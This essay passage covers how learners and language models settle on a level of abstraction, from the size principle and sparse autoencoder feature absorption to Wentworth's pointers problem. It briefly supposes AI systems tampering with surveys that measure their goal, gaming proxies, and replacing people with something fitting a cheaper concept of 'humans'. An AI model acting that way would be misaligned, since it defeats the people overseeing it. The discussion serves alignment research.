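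P(category | examples) ∝ prior weight × (1/size)ⁿ

A category that doesn't contain all the examples gets a probability of zero. Among those that do, a smaller category predicts the examples better than a larger one, and its advantage multiplies with each new example. Xu and Tenenbaum call this the size principle.

Suppose that the relative sizes of the categories "Dalmatian", "dog" and "animal" are 1, 10 and 100, and that their prior weights are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. After one Dalmatian, the weights become 0.1/1 = 0.1, 0.8/10 = 0.08 and 0.1/100 = 0.001. Dividing each by their total, 0.181, gives the probabilities in the second row below:

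| Examples of the word | "Dalmatian" | "Dog" | "Animal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| One Dalmatian | 55% | 44% | 0.6% |
| Two Dalmatians | 93% | 7% | under 0.1% |
| Three Dalmatians | 99% | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| A Dalmatian, a terrier and a mongrel | 0% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

When a learner hears a new word used for three Dalmatians, every meaning that fit the first one still fits, including "dog". But if the word meant "dog", it would be a suspicious coincidence for all three examples to be Dalmatians. A learner can therefore infer that a word has a narrow meaning without ever hearing what it doesn't apply to.

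This depends on how the examples came about. If a child lived at a fire station where every dog was a Dalmatian, the child would see only Dalmatians whether the word meant "Dalmatian", "dog" or "animal", so seeing three of them would be no coincidence. The size of the category would then not affect the calculation, and "dog" would stay at 80% however many Dalmatians the child saw.

Xu and Tenenbaum tested the model on 22 adults, who saw photographs labelled with invented words such as "fep" and picked out the other feps from 24 pictures. After one example, such as a Dalmatian, participants chose 96% of the pictures of the same specific kind (other Dalmatians), 76% of the other pictures in the same basic category (other dogs) and 9% of the rest in the same general category (other animals). After three examples of the same specific kind, the figures were 95%, 16% and 1%. After three different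 dogs, participants extended the word to other dogs but hardly ever to other animals. They extended it to nearly all the animals when the examples were different animals.

The learner in the worked example generalizes less readily than these adults. After one Dalmatian, it gives only a 45% chance that the word applies to another kind of dog. To reach 76% with the same prior weights, it would have to treat dogs as a category only about two and a half times as large as Dalmatians, instead of ten times.

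Young children also narrowed their guesses after several similar examples, but less sharply than adults. According to course slides from UC Irvine (2012), in one of the two experiments with children, their guesses from a single example were graded and showed little preference for the basic level. The strong preference that Rosch and colleagues found in naming may therefore be weaker when a child is learning a new word.

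The model works only if the learner starts with a short list of candidates. The experiment used 45 objects, which form about 35 trillion possible sets. If a learner gave every set the same prior weight, the size principle would always favour the set containing only the examples already seen, and the learner would have no reason to apply the word to anything new. Xu and Tenenbaum avoid this by giving almost all of these sets a prior weight of zero. The remaining candidates are groups of similar objects, with smaller groups nested inside larger ones.

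This arrangement fits the shared-candidates reply, but it doesn't show that the list of candidates comes from the world. Xu and Tenenbaum built the list from similarity ratings by the participants, whom they had told to base the ratings on the aspects of the objects that had guided their choices of words. The model also qualifies Wentworth's argument from how quickly babies learn words, since hearing a word used for one Dalmatian can leave its level in doubt even when the list is short.

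### Do three examples really narrow a word?

In 2011, John Spencer and colleagues questioned whether people reason about coincidences in this way. They found that several examples of one specific kind narrowed people's guesses only when they appeared side by side. When the examples appeared one after another, the effect disappeared, even with six of them. The Bayesian model treats the two cases the same. Spencer and colleagues therefore attributed the effect to attention, memory and visual comparison: people can easily notice the spots that three Dalmatians share when the dogs are next to one another.

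Molly Lewis and Michael Frank replied in 2018 with 12 experiments on 600 people. They reproduced both sets of results, but found that the effect persisted when the examples appeared one at a time. The order of the trials mattered more. In Xu and Tenenbaum's experiment, participants learned words from one example before learning any from three. Someone who has just learned a word from one example may take the extra Dalmatians as a hint that the experimenter now means something narrower.

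These replications strengthen the evidence for the effect, but they also suggest that it depends on more than the number and variety of examples. People also consider why they are seeing these examples, so two learners with the same candidates and the same three Dalmatians could settle on different levels if they had different ideas about what the teacher was doing.

### Efficient naming across languages

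Speakers of a language also have to settle collectively on how finely to divide things. Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues have studied this with the information bottleneck, the trade-off between how much information a summary keeps and how much it helps to predict. In their model of colour naming, a speaker with a colour in mind says a word, and a listener tries to work out the colour from the word. More words allow greater accuracy but require the speaker to make finer distinctions.

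A 2018 study applied the model to English, which has eleven main colour words, and to 110 languages from non-industrial societies, some of which have only a few. Nearly all of these languages came close to the best accuracy possible for the amount of information their words carried, so a language with few colour words can be close to the best coarse system, just as English is close to the best finer one.

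*Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) extends the work to names for containers and animals. Dutch and French container names are also close to the limit. For animals, the study compares how categories divide in the model with how animal vocabularies tend to grow across languages, and the model reproduced the main tendencies. This is evidence about the order in which languages add finer distinctions, but it doesn't show that each language's animal names are close to the limit.

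These results support a version of the shared-candidates reply in which the candidates are whole systems of words. The limit on accuracy is much the same for everyone, and communities choose how fine a system to use. A community that makes dyes may need more colour words, and one that gathers plants may need more plant names. But the limit in the colour model depends on human eyesight as well as on light, so an agent with different senses could have a different set of efficient systems.

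Efficient categories also don't need sharp boundaries. The model predicts that speakers of the same language will name some colours inconsistently, and it broadly accounts for similar disagreements among Dutch and French speakers about what to call containers. Two people can share a set of words, and so a level of detail, but disagree about whether an object is a bottle or a jar.

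## Which levels trained networks represent

People's vocabularies can't show how a mind with different senses would divide up the world. Neural networks have no human senses or needs, and researchers can record all their internal activity. But this record, like that of the MOS 6502, is very hard to interpret. Researchers need a tool to find concepts in it, and the tool can affect the level of the concepts they find.

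### Features that split and features with holes

One popular tool is the sparse autoencoder. When a language model reads a word, its activity at any one layer is a list of numbers, often thousands of them. A sparse autoencoder learns to rewrite each such list x as a sum of a few items from a dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each item, or feature, has a fixed direction dᵢ and a strength fᵢ, which is zero for most inputs. The term b is a constant. Training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding x accurately with few features at a time. The researcher sets the dictionary size m, then works out what each feature stands for by looking at the text that activates it.

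A dictionary's size affects the level its features represent. A small dictionary may have one feature for punctuation marks where a larger one has separate features for full stops, commas and question marks. Researchers call this feature splitting. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes the inputs that activate the broad feature as roughly the union of those that activate the narrow ones, which hardly overlap. The larger dictionary is then like a finer partition, which loses no information but no longer has a single feature for punctuation.

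A broad feature can also miss some of the cases it appears to cover. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features for the first letters of words, because the right answers are known. In one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, a feature responded to words beginning with S but not to "short", which activated a feature for that specific word instead.

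The network still represented the letter, since a probe (a simple classifier trained on labelled examples of the network's activity) could tell that "short" begins with S. The direction of the "short" feature included a small component that matched the probe's direction. Switching off the whole feature greatly weakened the network's tendency to answer "S", but switching off the rest of the feature while keeping that component had no significant effect. The network was using the broad concept of starting with S, which the dictionary had included in its narrower feature for "short". Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

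Absorption happens because training rewards using few features. In a toy model that Chanin and colleagues built, a broad concept is present in 25% of inputs, and a narrow one is present in 5%, always together with the broad one. A dictionary with a feature for each concept uses an average of 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 features per input. If the narrow feature's direction also includes the broad concept, the broad feature only has to be active in the other 20% of inputs. This dictionary reconstructs the activity just as well with an average of 0.25 features, so training favours it, even though its broad feature is inactive when the narrow concept is present. When the concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered each of them correctly.

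Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all the hundreds of dictionaries they tested. It was more common in dictionaries that were larger or used fewer features at a time. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, but cautions that the detailed experiment on "short" concerns one feature in one dictionary.

### Looking for a canonical dictionary

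Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, argue against some researchers' hope that a large enough dictionary would contain the network's true features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (none of its units breaks down into smaller ones).

To test whether a smaller dictionary was complete, they added features to it from a larger one, a technique they call stitching. If adding a feature helps the smaller dictionary rebuild the network's activity, the feature carries new information. If it makes the result worse, the smaller dictionary already had something similar and now counts it twice. In that case, they replaced the nearest existing features with the new one. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they sorted features into these two groups mainly by how closely their directions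 matched those in the smaller dictionary.

They applied this to GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. In a dictionary of 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary of 768. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". Many of the rest were finer versions of features in the smaller dictionary. The error in rebuilding the model's activity kept falling as the dictionaries grew, from 2.72 with 768 features to 1.14 with 98,304, with no sign of a size at which the list was complete.

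A "meta-SAE" is a sparse autoencoder trained on the feature directions of another sparse autoencoder, to test whether those features are atomic. One with 2,304 features, trained on the directions of 49,152 features, described each of them with about four of its own. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into features for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with E. Given only descriptions of a feature's components, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The components also resembled the features of ordinary sparse autoencoders about the same size as the meta-SAE, so the coarser concepts were still present inside the finer ones.

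However, a larger dictionary doesn't always give a finer view of the network's own concepts. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately. A dictionary with a feature for each colour and each shape needs two of its six features to describe a blue square, but a dictionary with a feature for each of the nine combinations needs only one. Training that rewards using few features therefore favours the combined features, even if the network never combines colour and shape.

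The components accounted for only 55% of the variation among the original directions, so most features were not simply sums of coarser ones. Leask and colleagues studied two language models and did not test very large dictionaries. They claim only that this method doesn't find canonical units, not that networks have none. They recommend choosing a dictionary's size to suit the task, which is much like choosing a closed description to suit a question.

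### Dictionaries with several levels

If no single size is right, one dictionary could perhaps hold several levels. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. In their main experiment, each of five nested sets of features has to rebuild the network's activity as well as it can on its own: the first 2,048 features, the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and all 65,536.

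This removes most of the reward for leaving holes in broad features, because the first group of features in a nested dictionary has to reconstruct the input without the later groups. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary dictionary of 300 features had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an ordinary dictionary of 1,000, "Lily" had its own feature, and the feature for female words no longer responded to it. A nested dictionary of 25,000 features kept both the broad feature and the one for "Lily".

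For Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 features active at a time, the results were:

| Measure | Ordinary dictionary | Nested dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of absorption for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed for each first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variation in activity explained | 72% | 70% |

Training took about 50% longer. The improvement is large, but it was measured on a spelling test, and a dictionary that does well on that test may still fail to separate "oak" from "tree". *Tree SAE* (2026), a later attempt to learn hierarchies, also uses first letters to measure splitting and absorption. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't guarantee the same useful features from one training run to the next. Researchers also have to choose the sizes of the nested groups.

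*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) builds the hierarchy into the dictionary. Each broad feature has its own small dictionary of 16 or 64 narrower features. At most one of these can be active at a time, and only when the broad feature is active. Trained on a billion of Gemma's activations on Wikipedia text, this design reconstructed activations better than an ordinary sparse autoencoder. One broad feature stood for marriage, with narrower ones for divorce and engagement.

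But a dictionary can be organized as a hierarchy without its levels being meaningful. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) compared six kinds of sparse autoencoder on three networks that process images. In a good hierarchy, "tennis racket" should be more specific than "tennis", and "tennis" should be active whenever "tennis racket" is. The design from Muchane and colleagues automatically met the requirement about activity but scored close to zero on specificity. Its narrower features were often more abstract than the broad ones, or had no clear meaning. Building a hierarchy into the design therefore doesn't guarantee sensible levels, though this finding doesn't refute the results on text.

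Most of the other methods found only two levels. The exception was a version of the Matryoshka design that nests the number of active features instead of the size of the dictionary. On CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, it placed about 1,150 of some 3,340 features at the third level or deeper. Even so, the broad feature often responded more weakly when a narrow feature responded more strongly, which Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption. Because the six methods ranked similarly on all three networks, Grandien and colleagues attribute most of the problems to how researchers train the autoencoders.

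### The geometry of broad and narrow categories

Researchers can also look for levels without a dictionary, by studying the directions that a language model uses for words. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) does this for 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. The paper describes the vector for "bird" as the vector for "animal" plus a second vector for what distinguishes birds from other animals. This second vector is perpendicular to the one for "animal", so each can change without affecting the other.

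This predicts that adding the "animal" vector to a language model's current state will raise the scores of all animal words by the same amount and leave other words' scores unchanged. The model scores each possible next word by multiplying its state with that word's vector. Suppose that after "I have a", the chances are 20% for "dog", 10% for "tiger", 30% for "flower" and 40% for "car". If the change multiplies the odds of every animal word by four, the chances become about 42%, 21%, 16% and 21%. An animal is now much more likely, but "dog" is still twice as likely as "tiger". Conversely, moving the state from "bird" towards "fish" should change which animal the model mentions without changing the chance that it mentions one.

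Park and colleagues first tested this geometry on Google's Gemma and later on Meta's LLaMA-3. Critics then found that random sets of words have the same geometry, and that even concepts with opposite meanings can be perpendicular in the required way. One likely reason is that the space has so many dimensions. With 2,048 dimensions, some direction nearly always gives the same score to every word on a list of fewer than 2,048 words, whatever the words mean. Differences between words on the list are then perpendicular to that direction. Slides by Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) on the same work show that the angles between concepts match their distances in WordNet. But the vectors for animals and birds would be related even if the words were random, because the list of animals contains the list of birds.

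Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, avoid this problem by using one word for each concept. They observe that words closer together in WordNet appear near each other more often in text. On their fitted curve, each extra step between two words in WordNet reduces this association to about 29% of its previous value. They prove that if the association falls steadily with distance, the directions in which word vectors vary most separate broad branches first and finer ones later.

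The smallest useful example has seven words. "Organism" is at the top, with "plant" and "animal" below it. "Flower" and "tree" are under "plant", and "bird" and "fish" are under "animal". With the fitted curve, the direction separating the plant branch from the animal branch has about 1.5 times as much variance as the direction separating "bird" from "fish". A model with room for only a few directions would therefore keep the broad distinction and lose the fine one, much as the information bottleneck kept A before B.

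Nava and Wyart found the predicted pattern in Gemma and also in word2vec, a much simpler method that learns only from which words occur together, so a network can represent several levels without a special mechanism for hierarchies. The pattern is better evidence for the levels than perpendicular vectors are, but it concerns the vectors for single words. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) extends the search to names of several words, such as "Babe Ruth", and to intermediate layers. It also distinguishes finding and changing the broader category ("baseball player") from the harder test of showing that the change fits the rest of the hierarchy.

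### How models' categories compare with people's

Older studies suggest that models match people better on broad categories than on fine ones. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2024) tested whether language models' representations could sort 1,112 concepts into 18 categories, such as "tool", "furniture" and "animal". Assigning each concept to the category whose other members it most resembled was right about 90% of the time. But the test left out subcategories and concepts that belonged to two categories, so it covered only one level and excluded the hard cases.

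*Semantic features of object concepts generated with GPT-3* (2022) compared object features listed by GPT-3 with those listed by people. The two sets gave similar broad categories across 317 concepts but grouped 45 land animals differently in the details. GPT-3 is very old, and newer models may be closer to people on fine distinctions. Neither study tested which level a model uses by default, so they don't show whether models have anything like the basic level.

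### Levels in the network and levels in the tool

The tools impose some of the levels that researchers find with them. One dictionary needed three features for each first letter and another needed one, although both described the same network. But the network contained the information about the first letter in either case. The experiment on "short" also showed that the network used this information to answer a question, which a description of its activity alone couldn't have shown.

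That experiment used a probe, which can find only concepts that someone has already labelled. A probe could confirm that a network has the concept "tree" but wouldn't reveal a level for which people have no word. A sparse autoencoder can reveal such a level, but its results can't then be checked against a known answer. A network might also treat "short" as a single unit that already includes its first letter. In that case, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes, the autoencoder's dictionary could differ from the features that generated the data and still describe the network correctly.

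Alternatively, different layers of a network may handle different levels. Zhang, Dong and Xu (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models*, divided the layers of eight models into segments for local, intermediate and global processing. The boundary positions were very uncertain in seven of the models, with intervals 17 to 60 layers wide in networks of 28 to 80 layers. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to gradual transitions, but these would be weak evidence for separate levels.

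The better-supported conclusion is that a language model represents many levels at once. This fits the shared-candidates reply, with the dictionary's size corresponding to the observer's limits. Asking which single level the network represents therefore makes little sense, but researchers can ask which level it uses for a particular answer.

### Human-scale data

Even if different networks represent the same levels, they may have learned them from people. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. The 2026 paper arguing that physics is a patchwork of theories explains the convergence more simply, saying that networks have similar designs and learn from text, code and photographs that people made, mostly about things of roughly human size. Adding satellite images, medical scans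 and protein structures would widen the range, but people would still have decided what to measure and how finely.

The clearest evidence for convergence is that detectors for edges and curves form in image networks of several designs, including some trained on pictures of places instead of objects. However, edge detectors are close to the most efficient way to encode almost any photograph, so finding them in many networks is little evidence about whether networks would also converge on "tree" or "forest". Researchers are also more likely to notice familiar features than strange ones, such as a neuron that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

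CLIP's features show human influence. Grandien and colleagues found a broad feature for "pool", with narrower ones for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. Swimming pools and billiard tables look nothing alike and share little besides an English word. The hierarchy that Nava and Wyart found also comes from the way people write.

But the world shapes what people write. Words for birds occur together partly because birds share ancestry, bodies and habits, so learning from people and learning from the world are compatible explanations for a concept such as "bird". The human-scale explanation is more convincing about which concepts a network emphasizes. It would account for a network that distinguishes hundreds of dog breeds but has no concept for most of the patterns in turbulent air. However, people also write about molecules and ecosystems, so even a network trained only on text learns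 about levels far from everyday life.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by training networks on data shaped as little as possible by human concepts, such as the simulated movements of molecules in a gas. If such a network came to represent temperature and pressure without training on any physics text, physicists' writing couldn't be the reason it represented the same quantities they use. Training a second network to predict the position of one molecule a moment later would then show how much the level a network represents depends on its task.

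## Pointing a system at one concept when several levels fit

If a language model already represents trees, species and ecosystems, the forestry service doesn't have to teach it these concepts, but must still get it to act on the right one. This is difficult because people's goals refer to things in their own models of the world, and the system has a different model.

### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth considers an idealized person who always chooses the action with the highest expected utility. This person's utility, like that of real people, depends mostly on latent variables, which are things people infer from what they see and hear, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. People don't care about patterns of light for their own sake, or about the positions of molecules. They also want the things they care about to be real, not just look real. For example,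 someone may hope that a person who went missing ten years ago is living happily, even if they never find out.

The pointers problem is to work out what these latent variables correspond to in the world or in another agent's model, and what "correspond" means. Some correspond to nothing, as when someone wants ghosts to be happy. "Tree" is more likely to correspond to something, because even an alien with a very different model could notice that examining one tree provides information about others.

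A system can't tell which of several concepts people care about just by watching what they do. Suppose a warden wants an island's rare birds to survive but learns about them only from surveys. Let u be how well the birds are really doing, o all the survey results the warden will ever see, and a the warden's actions. Let v(o, a) = E[u | o, a], the warden's best estimate of u. Every plan has the same expected v as expected u, so a warden who cared only about v would make the same choices. A system that learned v instead of u would work just as well until it found a way to tamper with the surveys.

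Asking people to rank outcomes has a similar weakness. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds, some of which have a genocide under way in an obscure country. People rank those worlds low only if they notice the genocide, usually because a picture happens to show a news report. The AI may then conclude that people want genocides kept out of the news.

### The last two bits

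Wentworth's argument from how quickly people learn words suggests that the problem is usually manageable, and we can put numbers on it. A one-megabyte image is a string of 8 million bits, so there are 2^8000000 possible images. A concept such as "contains a dog" answers yes or no for each one:

| Candidates | How many | Bits needed to pick one |
|---|---|---|
| All yes-or-no labellings of the images | 2^(2^8000000) | 2^8000000, a number with about 2.4 million digits |
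| A stock of shared concepts | 1,000,000 | About 20 |
| Three nested levels, such as "Dalmatian", "dog" and "animal" | 3 | About 1.6 |

Since people learn words from a handful of examples, they must start with something like the second row. (This doesn't show that the stock comes from the world, because two people may share it by having similar brains.)

Examples of a concept are much better at ruling out unrelated concepts than at ruling out broader ones, so someone who can supply 20 bits may not easily supply another two. Suppose there are a million unrelated candidates and each fits one image in a thousand. One picture of a Dalmatian leaves about a thousand of them, and a second leaves about one. But "dog" and "animal" remain, because they fit every picture of a Dalmatian.

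The Bayesian learner described earlier could still infer the narrow meaning, but only if a teacher drew the examples from the concept. A system that learns from whatever examples come up in its work is more like the child at the fire station.

### Protecting an island's wildlife

Suppose the warden tells an automated system to "protect this island's wildlife". The warden could mean the individual animals, the native species, or the ecosystem, including the way seabirds' droppings fertilize the soil. The table shows what each reading would most naturally recommend:

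| Situation | Individual animals | Native species | Ecosystem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil is drifting towards the beach | Stop it | Stop it | Stop it |
| A visitor's dog is loose among the nests | Catch it | Catch it | Catch it |
| Introduced rats are eating seabirds' eggs and chicks | Don't poison the rats | Poison the rats | Poison the rats |
| A native tortoise is extinct, but a similar foreign one could spread the same seeds | Only if the tortoises would do well | No need to bring it in | Bring it in |

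The tortoise example is real. Conservationists brought giant tortoises from Aldabra to a small island off Mauritius to replace an extinct species that had eaten and spread the seeds of native trees.

If the three readings start out equally likely, the system has 1.58 bits of uncertainty, and no number of days with oil slicks and loose dogs will reduce it. Finding out what the warden would do about the rats removes 0.92 bits on average. If the warden would poison them, the tortoise decision then distinguishes the species reading from the ecosystem reading.

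Environmental philosophers have argued about this conflict for decades. In 1980, J. Baird Callicott contrasted animal liberation, which is concerned with the suffering of individual animals, with Aldo Leopold's land ethic, under which the rightness of an action depends on its effects on the whole community of living things. Callicott argued that under the land ethic, killing deer could be a duty where their numbers were ruining the land. Mark Sagoff went further in 1984 and argued that an environmentalist can't be an animal liberationist. He pointed out that nature is so full of starvation and disease that someone who took animal suffering seriously might have to turn wilderness into well-run farms. Callicott later tried to reconcile the two views by treating people as members of several communities, each with its own duties. But someone still has to decide which duty comes first when they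 conflict, as they do with the rats on the island.

The US National Park Service had to make this decision on Anacapa, three islets off California where black rats were eating the eggs of a small seabird called Scripps's murrelet. In 2001 and 2002, helicopters dropped poisoned bait to kill every rat. The Fund for Animals, an animal-protection group, tried to stop the operation in court and failed. The bait also killed Anacapa deer mice, a subspecies found nowhere else, so the Park Service and its partners treated the islets in two stages, a year apart, and kept some mice in captivity to release afterwards. The rats disappeared, the murrelets bred more successfully, and the mouse subspecies recovered, although the plan did nothing to protect the individual mice that ate the bait.

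Choosing a level doesn't settle every question about the rats. Suppose poisoning 5,000 of them would save 1,000 chicks a year. A system that counted the deaths of individual animals might favour the poison, because after five years it would have saved as many chicks as it had killed rats. A system with a rule against killing animals would refuse to use it. Both systems work at the level of individual animals, but they differ in how they weigh killing an animal against letting one die.

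### Why agreement on most days isn't enough

A concept that gives the right answer on 364 days of the year may not be a good approximation, as Wentworth explains in *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023). He accepts that an approximate target is fine if it is roughly right everywhere. Suppose the target's score for a plan never differs from the plan's true value by more than ε. The true value of the highest-scoring plan is then within 2ε of the best possible plan's, because the chosen plan's score is at most ε too high and the best plan's score is at most ε too low.

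The trouble comes from targets that are accurate in most situations and completely wrong in others. In Wentworth's example, planners judge a Soviet factory by the number of nails it makes, so it produces huge numbers of useless thumbtacks. When they judge it by weight instead, it produces big, useless lumps of metal. Number and weight were both reasonable measures of output until the factory started trying to maximize them.

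The three readings of "wildlife" don't meet Wentworth's condition, because they differ widely on how to treat the rats. The conflict is also likely to come up much sooner than one day in 365 would suggest, because a system trying to save the island's species will look for whatever threatens them most and soon find the rats.

### Too many natural abstractions

The main candidates for "wildlife" are easy to list, but it's unclear what they are for "human values", the subject of Steiner's argument that there are too many natural abstractions. In the hopeful version of Wentworth's plan, people and an AI have nearly the same concept of human values, and people only have to activate the AI's copy. This would fail if human values weren't a natural abstraction. Steiner points out that it could also fail if many versions of them were, since people would then have to tell those versions apart.

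Steiner uses a thermostat to show where the many versions come from. In an ordinary house, it's useful to say the thermostat wants the house to be at 20 degrees. If someone blocks the vents to the upper floor, the thermostat doesn't try to unblock them, and now it seems to want only the ground floor at 20 degrees. A description that covers more situations has to mention more of the wiring and less of what the thermostat "wants", until it is just physics. Similarly, a person who would have eaten fresh fruit in the Stone Age eats crisps today. We could say the person wants fruit, or wants things that taste good, or we could describe their nerves and hormones. Steiner thinks none of these levels is where the person's true values are.

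*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that the most natural abstraction is a minimal model of what the different versions of human values have in common, rather than any particular version. Its author suggests that this may be the model most systems would learn from data produced by people. One reader objected that the reply seems to concede Steiner's point, since the values people would want a system to pursue are apparently not the natural abstraction. Another asked what anyone could use the minimal model for. The author thought it would be a safe target for an AI to optimize, but didn't argue for this.

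The objection seems right, at least for a powerful system. All three readings of "wildlife" require animals on the island. A system that pursued only this shared requirement could fill the island with chickens, which would satisfy none of the readings. The shared requirement is more useful as a limit on a system's actions than as a goal to maximize.

### Is there a true level to find?

Commenters on Wentworth's post about the pointers problem discussed whether there is a single right version of human values. One compared human values to rational approximations of pi. The number 3 is easy to remember but inaccurate, 22/7 is more accurate, and 355/113 is more accurate still but harder to remember. For a fence around a round pond 100 metres across, using 3 leaves the fence about 14 metres short, while 22/7 makes it only 13 centimetres too long. None of these fractions is the single right approximation,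 because the best one depends on how much accuracy someone needs. The commenter thought human values were similar, except that they involve vastly more trade-offs than the one between simplicity and precision.

Wentworth agreed that someone could model a human body as wanting different things at different levels, but he denied that this makes the phrase "human values" ambiguous. Suppose he builds a robot and writes a utility function into its program. Someone who studied the robot's circuits might attribute different goals to it from someone who studied its code. But when Wentworth talks about "the utility function I hard-coded into the robot", he means one particular thing. The phrase refers to something in his own model of the world, and that model determines which level he means.

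This answer works well when the speaker already has a definite concept in mind. If a biologist who has spent years on seabird conservation asks for help protecting an island's wildlife, they almost certainly mean its native species or its ecosystem. The manager of an animal sanctuary who uses the same words probably means the individual animals. A system can often get the missing bits from knowing who is speaking. But a new warden who has never thought about rats may not have a concept precise enough to settle what should happen to them. Then there is nothing yet for the system to discover, and the comparison with pi is more accurate. It may even understate the problem, because the fractions all approximate the same number, while the warden's words may not point to any single concept.

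In *Reducing Goodhart*, a sequence of five essays, Steiner tries to do without true values. In the last essay, *Goodhart*, he argues that researchers should work out how a system can learn values without assuming that there is one correct set. He challenges anyone with a favourite method of detecting values to explain how it models people, justify that choice, and compare it with reasonable alternatives. This is sensible advice even for someone who agrees with Wentworth, since any method of reading values from behaviour must choose a level at which to describe it.

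### Which concepts will match

In the cases so far, the system's own model has contained all the candidates. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that advanced AI is likely to destroy humanity, is less confident that it would. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, a 2024 post, Wentworth traces most of their disagreements to the natural abstraction hypothesis, which he thinks Yudkowsky basically rejects. Wentworth gives Yudkowsky's side a 10–20% chance of being right. If human concepts couldn't be translated into an AI's at all, an AI couldn't reliably follow instructions, because it couldn't represent what they meant. Even an AI that wanted to keep humans around would be using its own concept of "humans", and might replace people with something that fit that concept but took fewer resources.

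Yudkowsky's reply was more moderate. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI, and he expects some match between its concepts and ours where they serve only to predict the natural world. He expects a worse match for concepts about possible actions, and the worst for reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. "Easy to understand" is an example, because what is easy depends on who is trying to understand it. An AI might have no general notion of effort and instead sort problems by which of its methods work on them. Yudkowsky considers human values heavily reflective.

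On this view, the system on the island would probably have good concepts at all three candidate levels, which are rats, species and the flow of nutrients. It would be more likely to lack a concept of what the warden considers worth protecting, which it needs to choose among them. Even the word "pest" combines a description of an animal with a judgement that it's bad. A commenter on *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) groups "pest" with "contamination" and "honesty" as words of this kind.

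Another participant in the 2024 discussion gave a good reason for more optimism. A system that predicts what people will do needs to represent what they value, including the values they profess but don't live up to, because these affect what they say and do. Today's language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so their training strongly favors learning such concepts. But a system can represent what people value without valuing it. Yudkowsky also worries that current training methods can't reliably aim an AI at any chosen goal, even one it represents well. Wentworth doesn't expect ordinary training to do this either.

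The mathematics of natural latents doesn't yet help much with this dispute. *A Test Suite for Concepts* criticizes Wentworth and Lorell for mostly using examples such as gases, dogs and teacups, and very rarely concepts like friendship or goodness. It proposes working carefully through a list that ranges from balls and oranges to monogamy and consciousness. The list also pairs kinds with individuals, such as dogs in general and a particular dog called Fido, which should help show whether the mathematics can distinguish two levels of the same thing.

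### Choosing examples that separate the levels

The most direct remedy is to train the system on cases where the candidate concepts lead to different decisions. Two well-chosen examples, the decisions about the rats and the tortoises, can help the system distinguish between concepts when a thousand examples of oil slicks can't. But the trainer has to think of the candidates first, and may miss one that no person would have considered.

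*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with giving language models exams designed for people. Such an exam is a valid test of a model only if the model misunderstands concepts in the ways people do. Otherwise, a good score may give only the illusion of understanding. The cases of the rats and the tortoises likewise distinguish only between three readings that a person might have. A system that had learned to protect "animals that visitors enjoy seeing" might poison the rats and bring in the tortoises, and the warden would conclude that it had understood "ecosystem".

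Wentworth would prefer to find the target among the AI's internal concepts instead of relying on examples. He stresses that researchers have to discover which units an AI uses for its concepts and can't pick units because they are easy to measure. If they succeeded, they could check directly whether the system was using "species" or "animals that visitors enjoy seeing". But they would probably find several suitable concepts at different levels, and would still have to decide which one they meant. They would also have to make sure that the concept covered every case it should, because feature absorption leaves holes in broad features.

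### Acting only where the candidates agree

A system that can't tell which reading is right could limit itself to actions that are acceptable under every candidate reading. It would clean up the oil, catch the dog and leave the rats alone. As long as the right reading is among the candidates, the system will never do anything unacceptable under that reading.

The drawback is that the system also fails to do things it should. If the warden meant the native species, a system that waited for agreement could let one of them die out, because the rats would go on eating eggs. The rule also becomes stricter with every candidate. If each one independently ruled out 10% of the possible actions, three candidates would leave 73% of them and twenty would leave 12%. The rule is therefore practical for a short list of distinct levels but not for the many versions of human values that Steiner describes.

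### Asking

It's often better for the system to ask the warden. Suppose it assigns a 90% probability that the warden would want the rats poisoned, and that poisoning them by mistake would be 100 times as bad as interrupting the warden. The expected harm of acting without asking equals 0.1 × 100 = 10 interruptions, while asking causes only one, so the system should ask. It should stop asking only when the probability of a mistake falls below 1%.

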